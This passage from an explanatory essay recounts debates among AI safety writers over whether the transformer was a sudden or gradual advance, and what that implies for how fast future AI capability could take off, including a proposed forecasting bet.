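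The argument restarted in March 2025 in the discussion of *A Bear Case*, a forecast by the AI safety writer Ruthenis (2025). He expected language models to keep improving without becoming general intelligence. He also expected someone to find a different approach later, probably in the 2030s, and disaster to follow within about a year. In the discussion, he gave the change from fully connected networks, the simplest kind of neural network, to transformers as an example of progress that was definitely not continuous.

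Thomas Kwa, another AI safety researcher, answered that this change took many steps. People first had to invent residual connections, recurrent networks and LSTMs, so at most the move from LSTMs to transformers could count as a single step. He also thought that a graph of language-modelling scores over time showed no jump when transformers arrived, only a possible change in slope that might come from a switch between two ways of measuring. He described transformers as better able to use the compute that people were already starting to put in, which then persuaded them to put in more.

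In Kwa's reading of Epoch AI's data, the slope after LSTMs changed by a factor of less than 2. Ruthenis's forecast, in which an innovation in the 2030s achieves in one year what would otherwise take eight, requires the slope to change by a factor of about 8. Kwa found it more plausible that a new architecture would appear in 2027, overtake transformers in 2029, and then speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 to 2. He gave even odds that the next big architecture would change only the slope.

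Ruthenis replied to Kwa that he had meant designs change discontinuously, whatever happens to performance. People did not invent the car by tinkering with horses, even though horses were the best personal transport before it. Kwa agreed that technologies often come from a different lineage than the ones they displace, but thought performance usually stays continuous when this happens. Cars in 1910 were only a little better than horses, and of the examples they had discussed, he counted only rockets as a real discontinuity.

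Ruthenis suggested an explanation for the pattern. A new approach starts out promising in theory but bad in practice, and people tinker with it until it is slightly better than the old one. It enters the market only then, so the graph of the best available performance stays smooth even though the technology behind it has changed completely. This is a good reason to distrust smooth graphs as evidence that ideas improve gradually. But the transformer is a poor example of the pattern, because it did not come from a neglected line of research or need years of tinkering to become competitive.

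Byrnes, who put the later refinements at less than a factor of 10, infers that takeoff is more likely to be sudden if a new paradigm gets close to its ceiling soon after it first works. The transformer partly fits this, since its basic design was nearly complete in 2017. But the ceiling in his estimate applies only to the core learning method. The models took years to become widely useful, as companies bought more compute, improved their data and worked out how to train models further after the first stage. A new paradigm would produce a sudden takeoff in this way only if most of the compute, data and training methods it needed were already in place.

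### Why one fact supports opposite conclusions

The two sides agree on much of what happened after 2017. They disagree about which features of the story will repeat.

| What happened | Gradual reading | Sudden reading |
|---|---|---|
| The gain was small at first and grew for years | People had time to see it coming | A first demonstration can hide how much an idea is worth |
| Rival laboratories had it within 16 months | No group could get far ahead with it | It spread because Google published it, which a company might not do now |
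| The gain depended on compute | Spending set the pace, and outsiders can follow spending | If the compute already exists when the idea arrives, the gain comes all at once |

The last row matters most, because the first two partly depend on it. By the MIT team's extrapolation, if nobody had tried a transformer until 2023, its initial gain would have been more than four times as large as in 2017, and nobody would have seen that gain grow over the intervening years.

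Christiano's reply to this kind of scenario starts from budgets. Spending 100 times more is easy when it means $1 million, harder when it means $100 million, and out of the question for all but the most important tasks when it means $10 billion. As budgets approach their limits, researchers test new methods close to the largest affordable scale, so a discoverer cannot quickly make the system far bigger. This limits growth after a discovery but not the discovery's initial size, which depends on how inefficiently the old methods used the compute they already had. On initial size, Christiano argues that people keep repairing old methods as they scale them, so a new idea has less waste to remove. The evidence from the transformer is mixed, because researchers did eventually repair recurrence, but mostly after the transformer had taken over.

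### A case chosen because it won

Everyone in these discussions picked the transformer after it had succeeded. The same period produced many ambitious designs that did not last, including some that experts found just as promising. Yudkowsky himself said that a big change more often gives a minor improvement than a major one. To estimate how often large insights occur, one would have to list ambitious changes before anyone knew the results, then measure the gain from each.

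Yudkowsky complained that "trend lines permit anything", because people can look back and find a line that fits what happened. People who argue for sudden change can also choose what to compare in hindsight. Ruthenis's jump looks enormous because it starts from fully connected networks, and it would look much smaller if it started from the LSTM with attention. The transformer's measured gain changes by a factor of 100 or more depending on the metric, baseline and years, which even a careful analyst has to choose.

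Cotra suggested a way to avoid both problems. The two sides would choose a set of performance measures in advance, extrapolate how each improves with model size, and bet on how many would jump above trend within two or three years. Any single measure might do so by chance, but the number of jumps would show how often new ideas beat scaling. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but doubted they could settle the terms. He expected that he and Christiano would make the same forecast from the same past trends, and he worried that developers would keep benchmark scores on trend by optimising for them while real ability departed from the trend.
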